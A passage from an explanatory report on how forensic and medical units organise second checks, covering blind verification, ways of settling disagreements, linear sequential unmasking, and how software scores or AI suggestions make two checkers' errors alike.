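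The problem was difficult. When Wong and colleagues later put it to members of scientific societies, 88 percent of the answers were wrong before the respondents saw the panel's conclusion. Seeing it reduced their errors, but the conclusion was correct, so the experiment does not show how many would have followed a wrong one. The problem also had a mathematical solution, and people who have made a mistake can often recognise a correct derivation. A face comparison has no such proof, so a panel of examiners might agree just as readily on the wrong person.

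### Rank

Confidence has some connection with accuracy, but rank may have very little. Among the people who answered RAND's question, those with more education or consulting experience were no more accurate. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* notes that face-matching ability ranges from near chance to exceptional, and that professional experience does not guarantee skill. A unit therefore has little reason to assume that its most senior examiner is its best.

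Seniority still influences decisions. In the Dutch firearms laboratory described earlier, when two examiners discussed a disagreement, the more senior examiner's conclusion prevailed more often. Inquiries into major rail accidents have pointed to an "authority gradient", a difference in power that affects what people say to one another. Equals can also influence one another. Dowsett and Burton cite Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people judging the length of lines gave answers they did not necessarily believe in order to fit in with the group.

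A second check is worthless if the senior examiner's view always prevails. In the face search example, two independent examiners disagree on 194 of the 1,000 matches. If they settled every dispute by tossing a coin, the unit would pass 20 false matches and lose 90 true ones, the same result as one examiner working alone. Letting the senior examiner decide gives the same figures, because the unit then adopts that examiner's judgements, and the other examiner's 1,000 judgements, which it also paid for, have no effect.

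Hiding examiners' names removes some useful information as well as their rank. Bang's pairs did better than a simple rule because they learned whose confidence to trust. A unit that tests its examiners on cases with known answers could get the same benefit by giving more weight to those with better scores. It could also pair examiners of similar ability for consensus discussions and keep unequal pairs for training.

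### Four ways to settle a disagreement

Organisations that ask for two judgements need a rule for cases where they differ.

| Method | Who decides | What they should see | Should they know who said what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on either flag | Nobody, because the rule settles it | Nothing more | Not relevant |
| Discussion by the two checkers | Both, each giving a revised judgement | The photographs and each other's written reasons | Preferably not |
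| Third person | The arbitrator | The photographs, then both sets of reasons | No |
| Group | A majority of its members | The photographs, separately, then both sets of reasons | Not until they have voted |

**Acting on either flag** is quick and keeps seniority from influencing how disagreements are settled. In a face search, where a flag means rejecting a match, the unit drops every disputed match. In breast screening, where a flag means a recall, a second reader can only add recalls, as in the Dutch programme. The reduction in recalls that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found is possible only in a programme where someone can cancel a recall.

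**Discussion by the two checkers** is easy to organise, but its value depends on how often the pair settles on the right answer. To do as well as an independent third examiner in the running example, they would have to reach the right answer on 80 percent of the disputed false matches and 90 percent of the disputed true ones. The face-matching experiments do not show whether trained examiners can do this. A unit should also decide beforehand what happens if the two still disagree, because otherwise the discussion can end only when one of them gives in. Where the match could lead to an arrest, the sensible default is to record no match or send the case on.

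A third person acting as arbitrator adds a fresh judgement only if they assess the case independently. An arbitrator who begins with the two opinions may simply choose the better-written one, or the one with the more senior signature. It is better for the arbitrator to examine the photographs and record a provisional decision first, then read both sets of reasons without names and make a final decision.

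The arbitrator will still know that the case is disputed. In the example, most disputed matches are true, and an arbitrator who came to assume this might confirm them all. The unit would then accept every match that either examiner had confirmed, including 36 false ones. Adding some undisputed cases to the arbitrator's list, including some that both examiners rejected, would make the habit of confirming everything harder to form and easier to detect.

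In English breast screening, disagreements between readers more often go to a group than to a third reader. Of the 46 centres in the trial that supplied the records on blind reading, 33 sent disagreements to a group of two or more readers who reached a consensus, and 13 sent them to a third reader. The comparison of blind and open reading does not show which form of arbitration worked better.

In theory, a group has a clear advantage over a single arbitrator if its members make independent errors. If three new examiners voted separately on each of the 194 disputed matches and the majority decided, about 7 false matches would pass and the unit would lose about 14 true ones. With a single arbitrator, about 10 false matches would pass and the unit would lose about 25 true ones. The majority vote would take 388 more judgements.

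The advantage disappears in the earlier example with 20 close lookalikes, where a group of three would let through 18.8 false matches and a single arbitrator 18.5. In such cases, a unit would do better to look for another photograph of the candidate, or someone who uses a different method, than to add more examiners of the same kind.

A group that talks before it votes also risks losing its advantage on ordinary cases, since members may follow whoever speaks first. Members should therefore write down their decisions before the meeting. The two original examiners should send their reasons but not attend, because otherwise a group of three may consist of one new person and two people defending their earlier answers.

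None of these methods helps when both checkers make the same mistake, because no disagreement arises. Some English centres also sent cases to arbitration when both readers had recommended recall, to keep the recall rate down. A face unit could do the same with matches that both examiners have confirmed. In the example, that would add 733 cases to arbitration, nearly all of them true matches, so a unit would probably arbitrate only the few that could lead to an arrest.

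### Recording the judgements before anyone talks

Whatever method a unit uses, each checker should record a decision, a confidence rating and the reasons before hearing what the other thinks. Zhao and colleagues recommend a version of this for hospitals, in which the second nurse checks the prepared dose against the original order and looks at the first nurse's verification only after finishing.

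After people have talked, they cannot reliably reconstruct what they would have thought on their own. Research on "confidence matching" also suggests that partners' confidence levels converge as they work together, so one partner's doubt may disappear from the record unless each partner gives a rating before the conversation.

Recording the two examiners' ratings separately also makes discussion less necessary. If averaging the ratings works as well as discussing them, as Jeckeln and colleagues found, the unit gets most of the benefit without a discussion. It can then discuss only the cases where the ratings support different conclusions.

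They also let a manager see how disputes end. Suppose that over a year junior examiners change their answers in 45 of the 50 cases they discuss with a senior colleague. The senior colleagues may have been right each time, but the pattern gives the manager a reason to test both groups on cases with known answers. If the file contained only agreed decisions, the manager would see 50 successful consensus checks.

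For a disputed match, a unit could run the discussion as follows.

1. Both examiners lock their decisions, ratings and reasons, and a coordinator compares them.
2. The coordinator gives each examiner the other's reasons, without a name or a confidence rating.
3. Each examiner goes back to the photographs, checks the other's points against them, and records a revised decision and what changed it.
4. If the revised decisions agree, that is the result. If they differ, the case goes to arbitration, and nobody is under pressure to agree.
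5. The file keeps the original judgements, the revised ones and the final decision.

Leaving the confidence rating out of step 2 is a judgement call. The contrast experiments suggest that sharing it helps partners of similar ability, but examiners on a face search often cannot tell whether their abilities are similar. They can, however, check the reasons. The coordinator can still use the ratings to average the two judgements.

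Written exchange is slower than talking, and it is awkward to describe the shape of a nostril in writing. Examiners who need to point to a feature can mark a copy of the photograph. In a unit with only two examiners, removing names does not hide who wrote each set of reasons. Such a unit can still record judgements first, but should send unresolved disputes to an arbitrator elsewhere.

Some people will also defend a decision more stubbornly once they have put it in writing. This is a drawback, but the participants in Bahrami's experiments gave separate answers before every discussion, and the well-matched pairs still gained from talking. If an examiner refuses to reconsider, the case goes to a third person with both sets of reasons attached, whereas in a joint check the same stubbornness might have decided the outcome.

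## Linear sequential unmasking: controlling the order of information

Writing down a judgement before talking protects a checker from a colleague's opinion, but the evidence can also mislead an examiner who looks at it in the wrong order. In the Madrid bombing case, a computerised fingerprint search identified Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, as a possible source of a print from the scene. According to Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, the FBI's examiners compared his prints with the crime-scene print side by side, without first evaluating each alone. They declared a match with "100%" certainty. The Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that this method had probably encouraged circular reasoning.

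A crime-scene print is often smudged or partial, so a dark spot could be ridge detail or dirt. An examiner who has just seen a ridge split in two on the suspect's print will look for a split at the same place in the smudge, and may well see one. That split then counts as evidence against the suspect, although the examiner would not have seen it without the suspect's print. Similarly, a face examiner who has studied the candidate's cleft chin could read a shadow in the robbery still as a cleft.

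In *linear sequential unmasking*, an examiner records a judgement of the unknown item before seeing the reference it will be compared with.

### How the method developed

The idea began with DNA analysis. A DNA profile lists the genetic variants, called alleles, that a person has at certain places in the genome. A crime-scene sample may mix several people's DNA, or contain too little for the test to detect every allele. If the suspect has an allele that the test did not find in the sample, an analyst who knows the suspect's profile may decide that the test missed it. An analyst who does not know the profile has to judge from the sample alone how likely the test was to miss alleles.

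Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed splitting the work between a case manager, who knows the case, and an analyst, who does not. The analyst first works out which alleles the sample contains, how many people contributed to it and how likely the test was to miss some alleles. The analyst then records which alleles would include or exclude a person as a contributor. Next, the case manager reveals the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim of a sexual assault, and the analyst updates the record. The laboratory calculates how common the remaining possible profiles are in the population before anyone compares the suspects' profiles with the sample.

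Krane and colleagues argued that laboratories could work this way, because they already interpret samples from crimes with no suspect and later find a match in a database.

Under this procedure, analysts could freely change their first interpretation after seeing the reference, provided they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), writing with several of the original group in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too permissive, because a documented change may still come from bias and the record only makes that easier to see. But they did not want to forbid changes, because a reference can alert an examiner to a real oversight. Their version limits the changes and asks examiners to rate their confidence at the start. They call it linear because the reasoning runs from the evidence to the suspect.

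Some forensic work has no reference to hold back. A pathologist or crime-scene investigator, for example, receives many kinds of information and has to decide what to look at first. Dror and Kukucka (2021) therefore extended the method to any forensic decision in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*. They also wanted to reduce random inconsistency, which can occur without bias. In one study that Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite, fingerprint experts who examined the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10 percent of the time.

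The expanded method orders information by three criteria:

- **Biasing power** is how strongly the information pushes the examiner towards one conclusion.
- **Objectivity** is how little its meaning depends on the beliefs or knowledge of the person reading it.
- **Relevance** is how essential it is to the task.

The least biasing, most objective and most relevant information comes first. Dahal, Chaudhary and Agrawal (2022), in *Operation Makalu air crash*, apply these criteria to identifying crash victims from their teeth. Their example of strongly biasing information is a leading question to the family, such as whether the dead person had a particular tooth removed. Telling whoever examines the body about a gap in the person's front teeth could also bias the examination.

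Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned the criteria into a worksheet. The user rates each piece of information from 1 to 5 on each criterion, with the last two reversed into subjectivity and irrelevance, so that a low number is always better. They suggest these ratings, based on earlier experiments:

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime-scene sample | 1 | 3 | 1 |
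| Suspect's sample, for comparison | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Another examiner's decision | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The suspect's sample is essential but strongly biasing, so the examiner sees it after the crime-scene sample. Quigley-McBride and colleagues note that it may be less biasing if the examiner has already documented the crime-scene sample. The confession is biasing and irrelevant, so the examiner should never hear of it. A laboratory could set a cut-off score above which the case manager removes an item, but Quigley-McBride and colleagues do not specify one.

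### One fingerprint comparison, step by step

Suppose a laboratory receives a smudged print from a window frame and a set of prints from a suspect.

1. The case manager gives the examiner the crime-scene print and any facts needed to read it, such as the surface it came from.
2. The examiner marks 12 features and colours each one by confidence. Seven are green (certain), three yellow (less certain) and two red (questionable).
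3. The examiner locks this record, and the case manager releases the suspect's prints.
4. The examiner compares the prints and lists every change they now want to make to the first record.
5. The laboratory's revision rule decides which changes the examiner may make. Both versions stay in the file with the conclusion.

Dror and colleagues add a safeguard for cases where the examiner has rated many features as uncertain. Before seeing the suspect's print, several examiners could assess the crime-scene print independently and then agree on what it contains. That way, they cannot read the suspect's features into it.

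Suppose the comparison makes the examiner want to add two features they had not marked, delete a yellow one that the suspect's finger lacks, and reclassify a green one from a ridge ending to a split. The two papers' rules lead to different results.

| Rule on changes | What the examiner may do |
|---|---|
| Any change, if documented (Krane and colleagues) | Make all four |
| A set share of the analysis, here a quarter (Dror and colleagues) | Make any three |
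| Additions only (Dror and colleagues) | Add the two new features and leave the others as recorded |
| By confidence (Dror and colleagues) | Delete the yellow feature; change the green one only after extra checks, or not at all |

The confidence rule is the most useful for a second check because Dror and colleagues suggest a blind review by another examiner as one of the extra checks. The laboratory can then spend the second examiner's time on changes that contradict something the first examiner was sure of.

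The additions-only rule stops examiners from deleting a feature because the suspect does not have it, but it still allows them to add similarities that circular reasoning may have led them to see after looking at the suspect's print. Dror and colleagues set no confidence rule for features that the examiner had not marked at all. One solution would be to count a late addition only if a colleague who has not seen the suspect's print can find it too.

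Dror and colleagues support restricting changes by citing an FBI study of examiners' markings, in which an examiner who made an erroneous identification had substantially revised the markings after seeing the reference. One case cannot show how well late revisions predict errors, because examiners may also revise their markings before correct identifications.

### How it differs from blind verification

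Linear sequential unmasking controls the order in which one person receives information, while blind verification keeps one person's conclusions from another. A laboratory can do either without the other. An examiner may fully document the crime-scene print before opening the suspect's file, then pass a signed "match" to a colleague, whose check is then not blind. Or two examiners may work without knowing each other's opinion, but both begin with the suspect's print. Both could then see the same nonexistent ridge split in a smudge, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

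In Swain and Guttmann's terms, blinding removes direct dependence between the two people, and sequencing weakens one of the remaining common causes. Neither does much to prevent a mistaken match when the wrong man's photograph closely resembles the robber, because an examiner can describe the still accurately before seeing the photograph and then find that the man fits the description.

### A combined protocol for the second checker

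The two methods can be combined in a face search, where the second checker makes a blind judgement before reading the first checker's reasons.

1. The coordinator sends the second checker the robbery still alone. The checker describes each visible feature, rates their confidence in it, and notes anything that the camera or the lighting could have caused.
2. The coordinator releases the candidate's photograph without the software's score or the man's name and criminal record.
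3. The checker compares the faces and logs any changes to the first description, under the unit's revision rule. The checker then records a decision, reasons and a confidence rating, and the system locks them.
4. The coordinator releases the first checker's decision and reasons, without a name. The second checker goes back to the photographs and notes whether each reason holds.
5. If the second checker now has a different view, they record it beside the locked decision, with the feature that prompted it. The case then goes to a third person.

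Step 2 leaves out the criminal record because of an experiment by Stewart and Kukucka, who asked people to choose among three candidates from a simulated face search and randomly gave one candidate a history of similar crimes. People judged that candidate more similar to the perpetrator and picked him more often, although all three were innocent.

The second checker's verification ends at step 3, and its result stands whatever happens later. In step 4, the second checker reviews the first checker's work, which requires reading it. On a strict reading, this appears to break the rules of the expanded method, because Quigley-McBride and colleagues rate another examiner's decision as completely irrelevant to a verifier, but the second checker is no longer verifying at that point. A second checker who rejected the match and then changed their mind after reading a colleague's argument should therefore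 not count as having confirmed it.

The review can catch a mistake that both examiners made. For example, the second examiner might confirm the match, then read the first examiner's reasons and recognise the scratch on the camera's cover described earlier.

In the running example, two independent examiners both confirm 733 matches, of which 4 are false. Reading the first examiner's reasons for all 733 would take about 24 hours at two minutes each and could catch at most those 4. In the version with close lookalikes, the same work could catch up to 13. Because of the time involved, a unit would probably stop at step 3 in most cases and reserve the review for possible arrests.

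### Tests of the method and its parts

The method depends on the claim that seeing the reference changes how people read the unknown item, and the evidence on this is mixed. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a 2011 study of fingerprint examiners by Dror, Champod and others as showing that it does. But Schiffer and Champod (2007) tested 48 forensic science students and found that neither the presence of the known print nor details of the case affected how they read any of the prints. Students may be more or less susceptible to the effect than working examiners.

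Miller (1984) found larger effects in an older experiment, in which 12 people trained in handwriting comparison examined forged cheques. Six received handwriting from one suspect and potentially biasing information about the case, and four of them wrongly concluded that the suspect had written the signatures. The other six received handwriting from three suspects and no such information, and all of them correctly eliminated all three. Because the groups differed in both the number of suspects and the case information, the result does not show which mattered. The experiment also did not test sequencing, because neither group documented the forgeries before seeing the suspects' handwriting.

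Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, discuss their experiment on the order of information. They briefed 308 laypeople on the task, then asked them to use a standard scoring tool to judge how likely an offender in an invented case was to reoffend. Some received only the information that the tool required. Others also received irrelevant information, either before or after they used the tool. The irrelevant information biased people's judgements equally in both positions.

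Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that the expanded method would remove irrelevant information, not postpone it. Oberlader and Verschuere replied that forensic psychologists have little guidance on what is relevant and often use irrelevant information, so removing it is harder than it sounds. The critics also objected that every participant was told the correct score after using the tool, which does not happen in practice. Oberlader and Verschuere said they did this to give everyone the same starting point.

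This second objection matters more for fingerprints and faces. Sequencing is meant to protect the first analysis, but because everyone was given the correct score, the experiment could not show whether early irrelevant information would have distorted that analysis. It did show that information can sway a final judgement even when it arrives late. If examiners respond in the same way, a colleague's reasons would influence the second checker in the combined protocol as easily at step 4 as at the start, and only the decision locked at step 3 would be free of that influence.

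All these experiments concern human work, apart from Stewart and Kukucka's, which simulated a machine's output. None of them tested the combined protocol.

### Laboratories that use it

According to a statement quoted in *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI Laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach after the Mayfield error, partly in response to the inspector general's findings on circular reasoning. Quigley-McBride and colleagues report that a growing number of forensic laboratories use linear sequential unmasking but few have published accounts of how they do it. The published accounts include Archer and Wallman's *Context Effects in Forensic Entomology and Use of Sequential Unmasking in Casework* (2016), on a field that uses insects found on bodies as evidence, and others from firearms and bloodstain work.

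The worksheet was new in 2022. CSAFE, the American forensic statistics centre that funded it, quotes Quigley-McBride inviting laboratories to join the initial testing and give feedback on how well it works. Document examiners now have an agreed term for the general method, which NIST's *Linear Sequential Unmasking (LSU)* entry defines using a 2025 report on their terminology. But a shared definition is weak evidence of how many examiners follow the procedure.

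### Objections and replies

Critics have argued that the problem is unproven. Jeffrey Wells, a biologist at West Virginia University, agreed with Krane and colleagues that a suspect's profile should not influence the interpretation of a sample. But he wrote in 2009 that nobody knew how often it did, so nobody would know whether adopting the procedure had helped. Brent Ostrum, a document examiner at the Canada Border Services Agency, reviewed the eight studies that Krane and colleagues cited in reply and found that several had tested only students and the rest conflicted. He wanted research done before laboratories adopted the procedure, in case it turned out worse than the problem.

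Krane and colleagues answered that Miller's "students" in the handwriting experiment included four examiners who had already qualified as experts in court. They also defended a 2006 study by Dror and Charlton, in which six fingerprint experts judged prints again in a new context. The experts abandoned 5 of 24 earlier identifications and 1 of 24 earlier exclusions. Krane and colleagues took the one abandoned exclusion as evidence of a false-positive rate of at least 1 in 48, about 2 percent, which they thought was high enough to justify precautions.

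The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The experts changed 6 of 48 decisions (12.5 percent), only slightly more than the 10 percent of conclusions that changed in the study of repeated examinations mentioned above. Some of the six changes may therefore have been ordinary inconsistency, although the comparison is rough because the two studies used different prints.

Krane and colleagues' better argument is about who should bear the burden of proof. People tend to see what they expect, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, so those who think that examiners are immune should have to show it. Krane and colleagues concluded, "When in doubt, sequentially unmask". This justifies taking an easy precaution even if its benefit is uncertain, but not telling a court that the precaution made the result more accurate. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which mock jurors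 gave more weight to experts who had followed procedures of this kind. If the procedures don't improve accuracy, that extra weight is undeserved.

The cost of the precaution depends on the laboratory. Krane and colleagues wrote that it costs virtually nothing because it mostly changes the order of existing work. But their protocol needs a case manager, and they acknowledged that laboratories might eventually have to reorganise to stop case managers from leaking information to analysts. A police unit with two face examiners has nobody to spare for that role. It could still get part of the benefit if its software withheld the candidate's photograph until the examiner had saved a description of the probe.

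The most serious objection is that the examiner may need the withheld context. Dror and Kukucka acknowledge that withholding some information could harm an investigation into a death in custody. Their example is the pathologist who examined George Floyd and declined to watch the video of his arrest before the autopsy, saying that waiting would avoid bias. In a *Letter to the Editor* about Dror and Kukucka's paper, Freeman and Strömmer (2021) argue that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are a pivotal starting point and that nobody should withhold them at any stage. They consider the dead person's race suitable to withhold.

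The criteria alone do not settle this. *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a paper on the order of evidence, uses them to conclude that a pathologist should examine the body before anything else, because the body provides objective, relevant evidence that is hardly biasing. Freeman and Strömmer would presumably answer that some findings on the body make sense only to someone who knows how the person died. The disagreement is about what counts as essential, which a laboratory has to decide for each kind of case before the first one arrives. Comparing faces is simpler because the examiner needs little beyond the two images and facts about how and when they were taken.

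Freeman and Strömmer also suggest a check for the influence of information an examiner has already seen. The examiner imagines that one detail is different, keeps the other facts the same and asks whether the conclusion would change. In their example, a powerful black man kneels on the neck of a slight, handcuffed white woman until she dies, and they ask whether anyone would list the fentanyl in her blood as a cause of death. A face examiner who knew about the candidate's criminal record could ask whether they would still confirm the match if the candidate had none. This takes almost no effort, but an examiner already swayed by the record may sincerely answer yes.

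## When both checkers see the machine's output

Blind verification hides the first examiner's decision from the second, but both still see the same face with the same score of 94. In Swain and Guttmann's terms, the software's answer is a common cause, which can influence both decisions.

Seeing the same score can make two examiners' errors dependent even if it makes neither examiner less accurate. Suppose the software gives high scores to 50 of the 100 false matches in the running example. Examiners who see the scores wrongly confirm 35 percent of the high-scoring false matches and 5 percent of the others, so their overall rate is still 20 percent. But if both examiners see the scores, about 6.3 false matches pass instead of 4. If only the first sees them, and the second wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches whatever their score, 4 pass.

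Hiding the score would remove only part of this dependence. A stranger usually gets a high score because he looks like the robber, and he will look like the robber to the second examiner too.

High agreement can hide the extra errors, as with the lookalikes earlier. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem in data labelling, where software proposes a label and people correct it. They point out that studies often judge the quality of such labels by how far people agree, but agreement may overstate quality if everyone started from the same suggestion. They also cite earlier work which found that errors were more systematic and less random when people corrected a machine's labels than when they did all the labelling themselves.

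Seeing the same machine output does not always make people's errors more alike. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) compares cancer diagnoses that people made with and without AI assistance.

Without AI, individuals were right 67.8 percent of the time, and the majority answer was right 70.5 percent of the time. With AI, individual accuracy was 75.5 percent and majority accuracy was 82.6 percent. Majority accuracy was also closer to what fully independent errors would have produced, falling 2.3 percentage points short with AI and 5.1 without it.

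One likely reason is that the AI corrected mistakes that many people were making, so the remaining errors varied more from person to person. A second checker can therefore add a lot if the machine's mistakes differ from those people make unaided. A second checker will probably add less in face search, because the software's wrong candidates are lookalikes.

### Four arrangements

A unit can make separate decisions about how much checkers see of the machine's answer and how much they see of each other's answers. The table assumes that neither checker sees the other's answer.

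| Arrangement | What the second checker starts with | What the two checkers still share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both see the machine's answer | The item with the machine's answer, score and marks | The evidence and the machine's answer | The same wrong suggestion can mislead both |
| Only the first sees it | The raw item, such as an unmarked X-ray | The evidence | The second checker has to do the whole task |
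| Both judge before seeing it | The raw item, then the machine's answer | The evidence, and the machine's answer once they revise | People may dismiss correct advice that arrives late |
| The second sees the evidence without the score or rank | The proposed item, with no score | The evidence and the machine's choice of item | The second checker cannot find what the machine left out |

The last arrangement works for checking a match that the software has proposed. The second examiner compares the two photographs without seeing the score of 94 or the candidate's place on the list, but still knows that the software picked this man out of a large database. The arrangement doesn't catch omissions, because neither examiner sees photographs that the software did not return.

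Giving the second checker the raw item helps catch omissions, as long as a person can do the whole task. A radiologist can read an unmarked X-ray, but a face unit could at most give the second examiner the whole candidate list, without scores or any indication of which man is under consideration.

### Sharing responsibility for a machine

People may check a machine less just because they know somebody else is also watching it. In an experiment reported in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic, opened and closed valves, and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, they had to click on two readings and compare them with the diagnosis.

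Half of the participants believed that they alone were responsible for the monitoring. The others met a partner, who then sat behind a partition and supposedly monitored the same system. They were told that only the team's result counted. The partners could not talk or learn each other's findings, so the checks were blind, but participants knew they had a partner.

People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner each checked 85. Pairs covered 125, counting every diagnosis that at least one partner had checked, but chance could explain their lead over people working alone. Two people checking independently, each as often as the lone participants, would have covered about 137, so the pairs achieved roughly half of the possible gain. Their lead was also mostly confined to the first eight minutes, because people working alone checked slightly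 more as the session went on and people with a partner checked slightly less.

This experiment measured checking but not error detection, because the automated system made no errors. Cymek's later paper, *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, measured both. Across two experiments, people who shared the monitoring and expected to be evaluated only as a team found 25 percent fewer automation failures than people working alone. The pairs' combined results were no better than one person's. Individual feedback prevented this loafing, and a second person then helped.

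If each member of a pair finds a quarter fewer failures than someone working alone, the pair should still normally find more in total. For example, if someone alone finds 80 percent of the failures and each partner finds 60 percent, the pair finds 84 percent, provided their misses are independent. With the same drop, the pair loses its advantage only when people working alone find more than about 89 percent. Either the lone participants were close to that level, or the partners tended to miss the same failures, as could happen if both were busy and skipped a check whenever the arithmetic became difficult.

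Earlier experiments on crews had similar results. In two that Cymek and colleagues summarise, by Skitka and colleagues and by Mosier and colleagues, two people using an automated aid made about as many omission and commission errors as one. In others, by Domeinski, Manzey and colleagues, people with a partner checked the automation less and were more likely to overlook its failures, but people working alone did so well that pairs had little room to improve on them.

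All these people monitored a continuous stream of output while doing other work. A face examiner who judges one match at a time and signs each decision is easier to hold to account. But if a unit records only whether the team got a case right, it creates the condition in which Cymek found the loss.

### Checking after a machine has marked its findings

People can also check less well even when they look just as much. In the circuit-board experiment described at the start, Cymek and colleagues tracked people's searches with the mouse method Cymek also used in the letter search. The robot had supposedly marked 91 of the 96 defects, making no mistakes until the last quarter of the session.

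Participants who followed the robot spent as long on the boards as those working alone, uncovered about as much of each image (close to 90 percent) and reported as much effort. Yet they found 3.3 of the five unmarked defects, while people working alone found 4.2. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the participants who followed the robot looked at defects without taking them in, as airline pilots in an earlier study looked at a cockpit display without noticing that the aircraft was in the wrong mode. The evidence for this is weak, because the sample was small and the difference in defects found is significant only on a one-sided test.

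If the finding holds, a manager who logs viewing times would think both checkers were diligent even when both were inattentive. As a rough estimate from the results, two people who both see the robot's marks would overlook about 12 of every 100 defects it misses. They would overlook about 5 if only one of them saw the marks, and about 2 if neither did. These figures assume that the two people's misses are independent, which understates how many defects they would overlook when both see the marks.

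Hiding the robot's marks from a checker still leaves the robot in use. People working alone found about 80 percent of all defects, so two of them would miss 4 in every 100. The robot alone missed only 5 in 100, and two people checking after it would reduce that to about 0.6. A good machine is worth keeping, and the choice is which checker sees its marks and when.

### Correcting an AI's answers

*Bias in the Loop* covers a task closer to office work. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 online participants to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, basing the wrong ones on errors that language models make. Each person checked ten tables alone, and only the last seven counted towards the results. Four of those seven came with a wrong suggestion.

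People caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82 percent of wrong digits and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that they had to understand the rules for what counts as a company's emissions to spot. Each rate is based on very few tables, but the differences are large.

Nobody in the experiment had a second checker. If two people with these error rates worked independently, they would both miss about 3 percent of the wrong digits and 48 percent of the errors about rules. As in Swain and Guttmann's tax-return example, a second look helps much more with slips than with misreadings. In practice, both checkers would probably miss more than 48 percent of the errors about rules.

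Beck and colleagues also varied the work involved in disagreeing. Some participants only had to mark a suggestion as wrong, while others also had to enter the right figure. Those who had to enter the figure accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

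For a pair of checkers, a shared incentive to favor one decision matters more than accuracy. If face examiners can confirm a match with one click but have to write a paragraph to reject it, both have the same reason to confirm. Requiring a written reason for either decision removes that incentive.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. This does not contradict Cymek's result on feedback, because these participants worked alone and could not leave the work to someone else. Attitudes mattered more, as participants who were sceptical of AI overlooked fewer of its errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. A unit whose examiners all like the software may therefore have another shared cause of error, and it may be worth including a sceptic in each pair.

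Reviewers who see a machine's output do not always defer to it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed court filings against defendants who had not responded. Reviewers with an AI assistant accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and they adopted most of its correct recommendations. The assistant was more accurate than unaided people on every legal requirement. When a machine is that accurate, permanently hiding its answer from both checkers would cause more errors than it prevented.

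### The order of the list

The order in which face and fingerprint software lists candidates also shows examiners which ones it rated as the closest matches. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, tested how this order affected 23 working fingerprint examiners. They slipped 3,680 candidate lists of 15 prints each into the examiners' normal casework and varied the position of the matching print.

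The matching print's position in the list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive. False identifications were more likely near the top of the list, and some examiners made them even though the matching print was further down. The equivalent in the face search would be an examiner who settles on the man at number one and never looks properly at number nine.

Each examiner in this study worked alone, but it is fairly clear that two examiners given the same list would favour the same name and neglect the same ones at the bottom. Shuffling the list once and giving both examiners the shuffled version would remove the influence of the software's ranking, but both would still neglect the same names. A separate shuffle for each examiner avoids this. The search takes longer, though, because examiners can no longer use the original order, which usually puts the right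 candidate near the top.

### Judging before or after the advice

When people decide before they see the machine's answer, the unit gets a judgement that the machine has not influenced, as the section on linear sequential unmasking explains. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for reviewing documents, requires reviewers to finish their own evaluation before they can open the AI's, then displays the two side by side. This order doesn't determine how people use the machine's answer once they see it.

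In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) trained 20 students to find cancers in mammograms. Software drew a red box around suspicious areas, and one image in ten contained a cancer. For 60 percent of the cancers the box was in the right place, for 20 percent it was in the wrong place, and for the rest there was no box. In one condition, the box appeared with the image. In the other, students gave an answer first, then saw the box and answered again.

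Students who answered before seeing the box missed 21 percent of the cancers, compared with 29 percent when the box appeared at once, and they raised no more false alarms. The improvement came from the images with a misplaced box. When the box was right, students who answered first missed 11 percent of cancers instead of 6. Kunar suggests that some students stuck to their first answer and dismissed the correct advice.

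The gain may be smaller than it looks, because the students only had to answer "cancer" or "no cancer", not show where the cancer was. A student who had missed the cancer, then saw a box in the wrong place and changed the answer to "cancer", got credit for finding it. Kunar thinks this kind of trust in the box explains much of the improvement. In a clinic, the same mistake could send a woman for a biopsy of the wrong spot.

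The balance also depends on how accurate the machine is. If software correctly marked 95 of every 100 cancers, and answering first raised misses on those from 6 to 11 percent, readers would miss nearly 5 more. To break even, they would have to find almost all of the 5 cancers the software missed. Judging first is most attractive when the machine is often wrong. A unit with very accurate software needs a way to stop examiners from dismissing its advice, such as sending every conflict between the first answer and the machine to a third person.

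In another of Kunar's experiments, students who could choose whether to see the machine's box asked for it on only 34 percent of images. They missed 32 percent of cancers, against 26 percent when the box appeared automatically, but raised far fewer false alarms. Readers may also search less carefully at first if they know that help is coming. Kunar cites an eye-movement study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers who expected to see the software's marks looked at less of the image beforehand.

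Kunar's volunteers were novices who judged most images in a second or two, so her results are better evidence of how people respond to advice than of how a trained examiner would weigh a face match. The volunteers also worked alone. If two checkers each recorded a judgment before seeing the machine's output, their first answers would be independent. But if both then changed their minds after seeing the same wrong box, their final decisions would share an error that their first ones did not.

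### AI as one of the two readers

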